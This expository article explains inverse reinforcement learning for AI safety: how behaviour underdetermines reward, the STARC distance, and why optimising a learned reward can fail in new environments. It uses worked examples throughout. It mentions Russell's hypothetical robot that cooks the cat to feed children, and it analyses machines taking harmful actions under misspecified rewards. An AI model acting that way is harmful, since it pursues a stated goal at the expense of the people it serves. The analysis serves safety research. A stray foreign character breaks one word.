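# Inverse reinforcement learning and AI safety: what behaviour data can and cannot reveal about reward

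## Inferring goals from behaviour and what a safety guarantee would require

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, the thing it is trying to maximise, from its behaviour. The term also refers to the methods for solving that problem (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most of it. AI safety researchers became interested in IRL because nobody knows how to write down what people want, but people reveal it, at least roughly, in how they behave. A machine that could infer people's goals from their behaviour might then be safe to use in pursuing those goals. Whether it would be safe depends on how precisely behaviour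 determines goals and on what "safe" has to mean.

### A morning in the kitchen

IRL usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. An example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is easy to describe this way (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Quanta Magazine, 2015). A domestic robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should learn that coffee is part of what this human values in the morning.

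In this example, which uses invented numbers, the owner can be in one of three states: in the kitchen without coffee, holding a full cup, or done with the morning. In the kitchen, the owner can brew or leave; with a full cup, the only action is to drink. The transition function gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. Brewing produces a full cup with probability 0.9; otherwise the machine jams and the morning ends without coffee. Leaving always ends the morning. The reward function assigns a number to each step: −1 for the trouble of brewing, 5 for drinking, and 0 for anything else. A discount factor of 0.9 shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so a drink one step away is worth 4.5 now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

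A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent follows the best possible policy after taking a. Q\* is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.05 for brewing and 0 for leaving, so the best policy is to brew.

Russell posed the IRL problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated it formally: given a decision process without its reward function, and behaviour that is optimal in it, find the reward function that the behaviour optimises. Two of the paper's three algorithms start from the complete policy, which specifies what the agent would do in every state. The third uses a finite set of observed trajectories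 (sequences of states and actions), which is all that an observer of real people ever gets. In all three cases, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

They had two uses in mind. One was scientific, to find out what reward a natural system is optimising; lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples. The other was to build agents that learn a skill from an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving to explain the attraction. A good driver trades off speed, following distance, lane choice, frequency of lane changes and distance from the curb. Recording such a driver is easier than writing the reward by hand, which requires an exact weight for each factor.

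### Copying the behaviour or recovering the reward

Imitating an expert does not always require recovering the expert's reward. Behavioural cloning, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes as the most basic form of imitation, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state, without using a reward. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) infers a reward that may not match the expert's unknown one, but still produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward.

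Recovering the reward is the harder task, but it is worth attempting because a reward can apply in situations that a policy does not cover. Ng and Russell held that the reward function, not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). A policy for one kitchen contains no instructions for a kitchen with a different coffee machine, while a reward for making coffee applies in both. Economists have long relied on the same reasoning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been very high for so long that past data provide little evidence of what buyers would do under low ones. The study estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed their behaviour under alternatives. Researchers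 have also applied IRL to very large amounts of human behaviour, at least for route choice. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It has 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using IRL to imitate a demonstrator and using it to learn what the demonstrator wants. An inferred reward that misrepresents the demonstrator's intentions is harmless in the first case as long as the imitation succeeds, but in the second it means the method has failed. Safety arguments for IRL concern the second use, because they involve a machine that optimises the inferred reward and does things no human demonstrated.

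### Three models of how the agent chooses

To infer reward from behaviour, a learner must assume something about how rewards produce behaviour. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The oldest assumption is optimality, which means that the observed agent takes only actions with the highest Q\*. In the kitchen example, such an agent brews coffee every morning. If the owner left without coffee even once, this assumption would rule out every reward function under which brewing is strictly better, even if one of them is the true one and the owner was just half asleep.

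The second model allows for slips. A Boltzmann-rational agent, of the kind that Ramachandran and Amir built into their Bayesian version of IRL in 2007, takes each action with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 1 the coffee drinker brews on about 95 per cent of mornings; with β = 0.1, on about 58 per cent. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. This makes frequencies informative in a way that they are not under optimality: if the learner knows β, the odds of brewing against leaving reveal how much better brewing is, where an optimal agent's choice would reveal only that it is better.

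Under the remaining model, maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus, α times the entropy of its policy in each state it passes through. (Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions.) The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational one, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q-function in place of Q\*. The soft Q-function values the next state by α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α), a smoothed maximum over the actions there, where Q\* takes the plain maximum. A Boltzmann-rational agent may choose badly now but values its actions as if all its later choices will be optimal, whereas the entropy model includes the later randomness in the values. The two models coincide in the kitchen example, which has only one real decision, but differ once decisions follow one another. Skalse and Abate give the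 example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. An optimal agent takes the faster route, but someone who might miss a connection has reason to go direct, and the entropy term roughly captures that caution.

These formulas don't explain why the agent sometimes departs from the best action. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same choice probabilities from an agent who never errs but whose rewards receive random shocks that the observer cannot see. Under this interpretation, the owner skipped coffee for a reason the observer couldn't see, such as being late for a meeting.

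### Why human values seemed learnable this way

The case for IRL as a safety method starts from the failure of hand-written objectives. Even for everyday tasks such as grasping objects safely or speaking politely, it is extremely hard to write a reward function that a machine cannot maximise in some unintended way (Skalse and Abate, 2023, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*). In the Quanta Magazine interview, Russell gives the example of a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. Feeding the children is a reasonable goal, but the robot lacks a value so obvious that nobody thought to state it.

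People's behaviour might reveal goals that they don't state. In his talk *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell calls human behaviour the best source of information about human values. He told Quanta that books, films and the web hold an enormous record of what people do and how others judge it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". According to the summary in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, his book *Human Compatible* advises engineers to stop building goals into machines and to have the machines work them out by watching people.

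Russell wanted proofs as well as good results. He described the aim as AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, and he hedged it: to the extent that behaviour reveals values, one could hope to prove that a machine will get most of them, and a machine with the basics right should be provably unable to do great harm. The slides of his talk go further and speak of "probably approximately aligned learning", with algorithms and theorems already in place. They also describe humans as irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and computationally limited, which is awkward for a learner whose behavioural model is some form of noisy optimality. (They sketch a variant, too, in which the machine stays unsure of the human's values and the human has reason to teach it.)

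Developers train today's language models with a method closely related to IRL. They have people compare pairs of answers, fit a reward function that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and then train the model to score well on that function. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats both these comparisons and ordinary demonstrations as human choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the Boltzmann rule applied to two options.

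### How good the recovered reward has to be

Regret measures how much a wrong reward function worsens the machine's performance. It is the difference between the highest total true reward that any policy could be expected to achieve and the total true reward expected from a policy that is best under the learned reward. A learned reward can be wrong in many respects and still have zero regret, if its errors never change what the machine does.

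A minimal guarantee, called the policy standard here, would require that the best policy under the true reward also be the best under the learned reward, in the environment where the learner observed the agent. This standard is weaker than it sounds because it permits ties. A reward function that is zero everywhere meets it, since all policies are then equally good.

A machine that fully optimises the learned reward may settle on any of the policies tied for best, and its search may take it into states that the observed agent seldom entered. The regret standard therefore requires every optimal policy under the learned reward to have low regret in the environment where the agent was observed. Skalse and Abate observe that it should be enough for two reward functions to share their optimal policies if the machine can compute one, but in most complex environments it cannot, so it is safer to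 require that both functions rank all policies in the same order.

The transfer standard is the hardest to meet because it requires low regret in environments where nobody watched the agent. Suppose the robot concludes that its owner gets 3.05 from running the machine and nothing from coffee. This mistake can't be detected from behaviour in the original kitchen, where brewing still has a value of 3.05, all three behavioural models predict exactly the same behaviour each morning, and the regret is zero. But if there is a thermos of fresh coffee on the counter and the bean jar is empty, pouring a cup and drinking it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the owner, while running the empty machine is worth −1. The robot still runs the machine, at a regret of 5.5.

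The transfer standard is hard to set aside, because an AI of any ability can almost never use a learned reward only in the environment it was learned in. A robot in its owner's kitchen differs from the owner in strength and speed, and may be able to order food in bulk, so it faces different actions and a different transition function in the same room. Its situation differs more from the one in which the learner observed a human as the robot becomes more capable.

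Each of these standards becomes a guarantee only when someone can show that the learned reward meets it. The improvement on Google Maps is good evidence that IRL is useful, but it does not bound the loss in a new situation. A guarantee is an upper bound on regret that holds for every reward function consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, because the learner cannot tell which one is true. In the thermos example, the two candidates could be a reward for coffee and a reward for running the machine. If the robot correctly guesses coffee and pours a cup, its actual regret is zero. But if the owner had cared about the machine, the regret would have been 3.05, so 3.05 is the lowest bound the robot can guarantee.

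The learned reward can differ from the true one for three reasons. Ambiguity, or partial identifiability, means that several reward functions fit the observed policy, even when the learner knows that policy perfectly. Misspecification means that the behavioural model does not match how the agent really chooses, so the true reward may lie outside the set that the guarantee covers. Sampling error arises because a finite number of mornings gives only an estimate of how often the owner brews, so any bound computed from them holds with probability less than 1. Skalse and Abate's 2023 analysis assumes infinite data, which removes sampling error but not ambiguity or misspecification.

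## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

To study ambiguity on its own, suppose the learner has the right behavioural model and can watch the agent forever. As *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes, the learner can count how often the agent takes each action in each state and divide by the number of visits to that state. If the agent keeps returning to every state, these fractions converge on its true policy, and similar estimates converge on the transition function. The only remaining problem is the algebraic one of finding which reward functions would make such an agent follow exactly this policy. Rudolf Kalmanرaised this question before IRL existed, asking in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control policies could recover the costs they minimise.

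Some reward functions fit the observed behaviour trivially. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the agent took in each state and 0 for every other action. If someone presses a button to make coffee and then drinks it, this second function implies that they want to press the button and swallow, with no further purpose.

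Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, which sets how reliably the agent chooses the better option. A learner can work out the scale of the rewards if it knows β, but otherwise it can't distinguish an agent with strong preferences from one that has weak preferences and makes fewer slips. This is a minor problem, since the units of reward are arbitrary. Potential shaping and outcome redistribution are more serious because they change what the agent appears to want.

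### Moving reward along a path

Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later along the agent's path. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

R2(s, a, s′) = R1(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The added terms work like a loan. On entering a state the agent receives γΦ(s′), and on leaving it one step later the agent repays Φ(s′). Discounting shrinks the repayment by a factor of γ, so the two amounts cancel. Over an endless path, the only term that doesn't cancel is −Φ of the starting state. The totals for all paths from that state therefore change by the same amount, and the differences between them stay as they were.

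An agent moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay or move to the other room, both actions always work, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under R1 the agent earns 1 for each step that ends in B. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10, the reward under R2 for moving from A to B is 1 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −8, and the same formula gives the other R2 rewards. The lower rows show Q\* for each action.

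| | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under R1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward under R2 | 0 | −8 | 2 | 10 |
| Q\* under R1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Q\* under R2 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 19 |

R1 rewards the agent for being in B, while R2 penalises entering B and gives its largest reward for leaving. Staying in B is still better under R2 than leaving and returning, even though leaving gives a larger immediate reward. The penalty for re-entering B is 8, so leaving and returning yields 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8, while staying for the same two steps yields 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Under R1 the same two plans yield 0.9 and 1.9, so staying is better by 1 in both cases.

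In both rooms and under both reward functions, the better action is worth 1 more than the other. An optimal agent goes to B and stays there. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping also lowers the soft Q-function by Φ(s), so the maximum causal entropy model can't distinguish R1 from R2 either. With α = 1, it also predicts 73 per cent. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

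### Moving reward between outcomes

Outcome redistribution moves reward between the possible results of a single action without changing when the reward arrives. The only requirement is that the probability-weighted average reward for each action in each state stays the same.

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, after which the game ends. One reward function assigns 1 to both outcomes. Another assigns 100 to one and −98 to the other. The gamble's expected reward is 1 under both functions, 0.5 more than the certain reward, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 gambles 62 per cent of the time under either. Its choices therefore don't reveal whether the gamble carries a 50 per cent chance of losing 98.

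Many people would refuse such a gamble if the numbers were pounds. But rewards measure how much the agent wants an outcome, which need not be proportional to money. All three behavioural models assume that the agent evaluates a gamble by its average reward.

The learner can also choose rewards for outcomes that never happen. In the two rooms, an agent that chooses to stay in A never ends up in B, so the learner can attach any reward to that impossible step without changing the behaviour it predicts.

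Together, the two transformations explain the robot's mistake in the coffee kitchen, where it concluded that its owner gets a reward of 3.05 from running the machine and none from coffee. If holding a full cup has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for drinking becomes 5 − 5 = 0, the reward for a successful brew becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and the reward for a jam stays at −1. Brewing succeeds with probability 0.9, so its average reward is 3.05, and outcome redistribution can assign that amount to both success and jam. Whenever an action is a means to a later end, potential shaping can move the reward from the end to the means.

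### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if potential shaping, outcome redistribution, or a combination of the two turns one into the other. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy policy, the other noisy model.

The reason lies in the odds between actions, which reveal the gaps between their Q-values when β is known: each gap is the logarithm of the odds divided by β. The odds don't reveal the overall level, because adding the same number to all the Q-values in a state leaves the odds unchanged. Cao and colleagues show for the maximum causal entropy model that this level is completely free. For any choice of a value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function on states and actions produces both the observed policy and those values:

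f(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here π is the observed policy, T is the transition function, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next states.

Counting the unknowns also shows why many reward functions fit the same behaviour. With n states and k actions, the learner has to find nk rewards. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities for each state, since they must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. Far more remain free if the reward can also depend on the next state, as Skalse and Abate allow. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions then has 100,000 rewards, one for each combination of state, action and next state. By their count of dimensions, behaviour supplies only 900 independent constraints on these rewards.

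Those 900 constraints are enough to rank every policy in that environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, outcome redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Every reward function that fits a noisy policy therefore gives the correct ranking. A machine that fully optimised any of them would have zero regret in the environment where the learner watched the agent, so it would meet the regret standard. This holds only if the agent chooses in the way the model assumes, which Skalse and Abate call unrealistic, and if the transition function and discount factor stay the same.

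Perfect behaviour fits more reward functions, because it shows only which actions are best. A reward function fits if each state can be assigned a value that its best actions achieve exactly and all its other actions fall short of, by any margin. Skalse and Abate call the changes in reward that this condition allows optimality-preserving transformations.

R3 is the same as R1 except that moving from B to A gives a reward of −2 instead of 0. The best policy is still to go to B and stay there. But the two reward functions rank some poor policies differently. Starting in A, an agent could stay there forever, for a total of 0 under either function, or move at every step, for a total of 5.3 under R1 and −4.2 under R3. Constant moving is therefore better than staying under R1 and worse under R3. An optimal agent never leaves B, so no amount of data from one can show which ranking is right.

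A Boltzmann-rational agent does sometimes leave B. With β = 1, it leaves on 27 per cent of its steps there if R1 is true, because leaving lowers its expected total by only 1. If R3 is true, leaving lowers the total by 3, and it leaves on 5 per cent. An observer can therefore tell from the frequency of these errors which ranking is right. Randomness alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent that took the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise tossed a coin would leave B equally often under R1 and R3. The extra information comes from the assumed relationship between how much an error lowers the total and how often the agent makes it, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

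Optimal behaviour is guaranteed to reveal the full ranking of policies only in environments with one state and two actions. Policies there differ only in how often they choose the better action, so knowing which action is better is enough to rank them. Skalse and Abate show that in every other environment, some reward functions share all their optimal actions but rank policies differently. Optimal behaviour can still reveal the ranking for some reward functions in these environments. For example, if there is one state with three actions and two of them tie for best, the third must be the worst, so the ranking is known.

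These results for optimal agents also assume that the learner sees every optimal action. If the agent always takes the same one of several equally good actions, the learner can't even recover the full set of optimal policies.

### Measuring the difference between two reward functions

When a learned reward is partly wrong, a safety argument requires a measure of how wrong it is. Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work. Over the four possible steps in the two rooms, R1 and R2 rank all policies identically, but the Euclidean distance between them is 13.5. Dividing R1 by 100 gives a reward that is only 0.03 from its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

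Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison). The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the part of each reward function that has no effect on the ranking. One way is to replace the reward for each action with its advantage over a fixed reference policy. The advantage is how much the agent gains by taking that action once before following the reference policy, compared with following the reference policy from the start. Potential shaping and outcome redistribution leave advantages unchanged. If the reference policy is to toss a coin between staying and moving, R1 and R2 both become −0.5 for staying in A, 0.5 for moving to B, 0.5 for staying in B and −0.5 for moving to A. R3 becomes −0.05, 0.05, 1.05 and −1.05.
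2. Divide each result by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. This removes differences of scale.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

The STARC distance is 0 between R1 and R2, 0.36 between R1 and R3, and 1 between R1 and its negative, so a distance of 1 means that the rankings are opposite. Two reward functions have a distance of 0.71 if they are unrelated, meaning that their standardised versions are at right angles. In its first step, the standard version in Skalse and Abate's paper instead chooses the smallest reward function that shaping and redistribution can reach. The versions give different distances, but they agree up to constant factors.

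This distance is useful because it gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Suppose a machine switches to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as its current one. Any true reward this loses, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst achievable totals, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. There is also always some switch of this kind that loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Skalse and Abate prove that any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

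If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, any two reward functions that fit its policy have a STARC distance of 0 in the environment where the learner observed the agent. If the agent is optimal, the distance can be greater than 0. Skalse and Abate expect it to be quite large in typical cases, though they don't calculate it.

### Choosing one reward function from the set

A learner usually has to return a single reward function, so it needs a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell used a maximum-margin rule in their 2000 paper. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the rule considers rewards that depend only on the state and picks the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Larger rewards always give a larger separation, so such a rule needs limits on their size. In the two rooms, with rewards between −1 and 1, it returns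 1 for being in B and −1 for being in A. With limits of 0 and 1, it returns 0 for being in A, and the apparent dislike of A disappears. The rule gives the same answer whether an optimal agent is pursuing R1 or R3, because the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods in effect make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which tacitly assumes a myopic agent. The reward for an action is then the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, up to a constant.

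*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the reward log π(a | s) always fits the behaviour, provided that the agent takes every action with positive probability. If α = 1, the exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in each state, which makes the soft value of every state 0. Future rewards then have no effect on the predicted policy, which matches the observed one. A learner can therefore get a perfect fit by copying the behaviour and taking logarithms, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. If R2 is the true reward, the agent accepts a loss of 8 on entering B because of what it will earn there later. Under the logarithmic reward, the same move reflects an immediate preference for moving over staying in A.

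The method in that paper uses anchor-action normalisation, a convention from economics in which the analyst fixes the reward of one reference action in every state, often at zero. John Rust did this in his model of when to replace an engine. The paper generalises the convention by letting the analyst fix a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state instead. The learner then estimates the policy by training a classifier to predict the agent's actions, and uses regression to find the one reward function that fits the policy and satisfies the constraint.

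In the two rooms, all of the following reward functions produce the same 73 per cent under both noisy models, with β = α = 1:

| Rule | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the logarithm of the policy | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Set the reward for staying to 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Set the reward for moving to 0 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

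These rules give contradictory descriptions of what the agent likes. If staying earns 0, the agent likes arriving in B, dislikes leaving it and is indifferent to being there. If moving earns 0, it likes being in B and is indifferent to arriving. But the rules are interchangeable for choosing a policy in these two rooms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward function that fits. The choice of rule matters when the transition function or discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the rewards.

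Other methods narrow the set by restricting the kinds of reward they consider. Some allow only a weighted sum of chosen features, and others allow only rewards that depend on the state. In the two rooms, a learner that considers only rewards for being in a room infers that each step spent in B gives 1.11 more reward than a step spent in A. The data can refute this restriction but can't confirm it. If R3 is true, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks the worse action 27 per cent of the time in A but only 5 per cent of the time in B, and no reward for being in a room can produce that difference. An agent that pursues R2 errs equally often in both rooms, so its behaviour fits the restriction even though its reward depends on whether it stays or moves.

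More observations can't correct a wrong choice among reward functions that predict the same policy. In a Bayesian method like Ramachandran and Amir's, the learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that reward function. Two reward functions that predict the same policy give every observation the same probability. If one starts out twice as likely as the other, it will still be twice as likely after a million observations.

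A rule for choosing among reward functions can be more than a convention if information from outside the behaviour supports it. Skalse and Abate discuss a learner that prefers simple reward functions, which could help if true reward functions are usually simple. But behaviour can't show that the simplest of several equally good explanations is the true one. Measured outcomes provide firmer support. In medicine, for example, a separate dataset might record how patients in each condition fared under standard care, and the analyst could use the average outcomes in place of an arbitrary zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tested this idea in an experiment with 20 actions. Adding an independent sample of states and outcomes, with no actions recorded, gave a more accurate reward function than anchor-action methods achieved from behaviour alone.

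## Optimising the recovered reward in familiar and new environments

Reward functions that fit the same noisy behaviour rank all policies in the same order, but only under the transition function and discount factor that applied while the learner was watching. Under other conditions the rankings can come apart. In the two rooms, R1 gives 1 for each step that ends in B, and R2 differs from it only by potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a machine optimises them with a discount factor of 0.5, so that later rewards count for less. Q\* then has these values:

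| | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\* under R1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Q\* under R2 | 0 | −3 | 7 | 10 |

Under R1 the best policy is still to go to B and stay there, but under R2 it is now to leave B and stay in A. If R1 is the true reward, a machine that optimises R2 gets the lowest possible reward, 0, when it could have got 2.

The shaping terms no longer cancel. The agent loses 9 on entering B and gets 10 back one step later, but at a discount factor of 0.5 that 10 counts for only 5 on entry. Every step that ends in B therefore carries a net penalty of 4, which turns the reward of 1 into −3. At a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty is exactly 1 and the agent is indifferent between the rooms. A smaller change in the discount factor can also make the reward negative if the potential is larger in magnitude. With a potential of −200 for B,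 lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 produces a penalty of 2, so the reward of 1 becomes −1.

A small change in the odds can change whether the gamble from the previous section is worth taking. In the even version, both outcomes are worth 1. In the extreme version, they are worth 100 and −98. At 50/50 odds, both versions average 1, which is better than the safe alternative's 0.5. If the chance of the 100 falls to 49%, the even version still averages 1, but the extreme version averages 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 98 = −0.98. A machine that optimises the even version will then gamble, while one that optimises the extreme version will take the safe alternative. If the extreme version is the true reward, gambling yields 1.48 less on average than the safe alternative. If the even version is the true reward, refusing the gamble yields 0.5 less than taking it.

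### How far apart the rankings can be

Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition function changes at all, even for one action in one state, some reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well have different optimal policies in the new environment. Any change in the discount factor has the same effect, unless the agent's actions never affect which state comes next. Both results hold for all three behavioural models.

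They also show that, whatever policy the learner observed, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, the distance between functions that rank policies in opposite orders. The true reward function may lie between two such functions, but it is still at least about 0.71 from one of them.

For a changed transition function, the proof solves two equations for each action whose outcomes have new probabilities. One keeps the average reward under the old probabilities the same, so that behaviour doesn't change. The other sets the average under the new probabilities to any number at all. In the gamble, with rewards x and y for the two outcomes, the equations could be

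0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.49x + 0.51y = −0.98,

and the solution is x = 100, y = −98. Two different lists of probabilities always allow a solution. In his doctoral thesis, which has the same title as the paper with Abate, Skalse (2025) concludes that the learned reward is "essentially unconstrained" in the new environment if the two environments differ in enough states.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right lands on the square to its right, or diagonally above or below that square, with equal probability, and moves in the other directions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. A second (with numbers slightly different from theirs, so that the averages match exactly) gives 5 for landing up and to the right and −1 for the other two rightward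 steps, with all signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour on the slippery floor can distinguish them. But on a dry floor, where the agent always moves in the direction it intends, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

These theorems describe the worst reward functions that fit, not the one a given learner will return. A learner that is biased towards small numbers would be unlikely to choose 100 and −98 over 1 and 1. But a guarantee has to hold for every reward function that fits, so it needs an assumption that rules out the worst ones.

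Skalse and Abate discuss restrictions on the reward function that would do this. If the reward may depend on the state and the action but not on the outcome, it can't be redistributed between outcomes, so the theorem about transition functions no longer applies. Shaping can still cause regret, though. Suppose the rewards in the two rooms depend only on the room and the action chosen there, and that the door out of B then jams. Under R1, staying in B earns 1 per step and pushing at the door earns 0. Under R2, staying earns 2 and pushing earns 10, so a machine that optimises R2 pushes at the jammed door forever. If R1 is the true reward and the discount factor is still 0.9, the regret is 10, which is everything the machine could have earned.

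For changes in the discount factor, their example of a restriction that works is much stricter, since it allows the reward function to reward only a single transition. Such restrictions help only if the true reward function satisfies them.

### Small average errors in the original environment

A machine can also go wrong in the environment the data came from, because in practice a learned reward fits only approximately. The natural check, its average error on data like the training data, can be misleading.

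Suppose the data contain two actions. The usual one makes up 99.9 per cent of the data and is worth 1 under both the true and the learned reward. The other makes up 0.1 per cent and is harmful, with a true reward of −10 but a learned reward of 5. Because the harmful action is rare in the data, the average error is only 0.001 × 15 = 0.015. But a machine that optimises the learned reward takes that action every time, at a regret of 11.

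An IRL learner that observed this one choice repeatedly would detect the mistake. With β = 1 and rewards of 5 and 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent would take the harmful action 98 per cent of the time, which the data contradict. The mistake is easier to miss when the learner estimates rewards from people's ratings, or extends them from familiar states to ones it has hardly seen. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1 because they rank the actions in opposite orders, but calculating it requires knowing the true reward.

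In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where the learned reward has a low expected error on the data distribution, but the policy that optimises it has high regret. They call a data distribution safe, for given tolerances of error and regret, if every reward function within the error tolerance leads to a policy within the regret tolerance. They prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow a mismatch.

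The example shows how both can be true. The machine chooses the harmful action only if the learned reward overrates it by at least 11 compared with the usual one. Since the action makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, this requires an average error of at least 0.011, so any lower error guarantees zero regret. If the action made up 0.01 per cent of the data, the error would have to be below 0.0011 to guarantee this. If the data didn't contain the action at all, even an average error of zero wouldn't guarantee zero regret. Rare actions are unavoidable when there are many to choose from. With 10,000 possible actions, at least one must make up 0.01 per cent of the data or less, however carefully the data is collected.

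Developers often try to limit the damage by keeping the machine close to the data. The machine then maximises the learned reward minus a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its policy has moved from a reference policy. If the reference policy is the frequencies in the data, the best policy multiplies each action's frequency by exp(learned reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example this gives:

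| Penalty weight λ | Harmful action taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8.2 |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| Copy the data exactly | 0.1% | 0.01 |

A heavy penalty helps a lot here, but it would limit a real improvement just as much. If the rare action really were worth 5, a machine with λ = 2 would take it only 0.7 per cent of the time.

Even with a fixed penalty, a small average error in the learned reward does not guarantee good behaviour. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches persist under this kind of regularisation. If the harmful action is ten times rarer, an average error of 0.015 is compatible with overrating that action by 150, so the action's learned reward could be 140. The machine would then take it almost every time, even with λ = 2.

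A hard limit on frequencies works better in this respect. If the machine may take each action at most ten times as often as it occurs in the original data, the harmful action can't make up more than 1 per cent of its actions and the regret can't exceed 0.11, however wrong the learned reward is. But the machine can never take an action that is absent from the data.

### Transfer with rewards that depend only on the state

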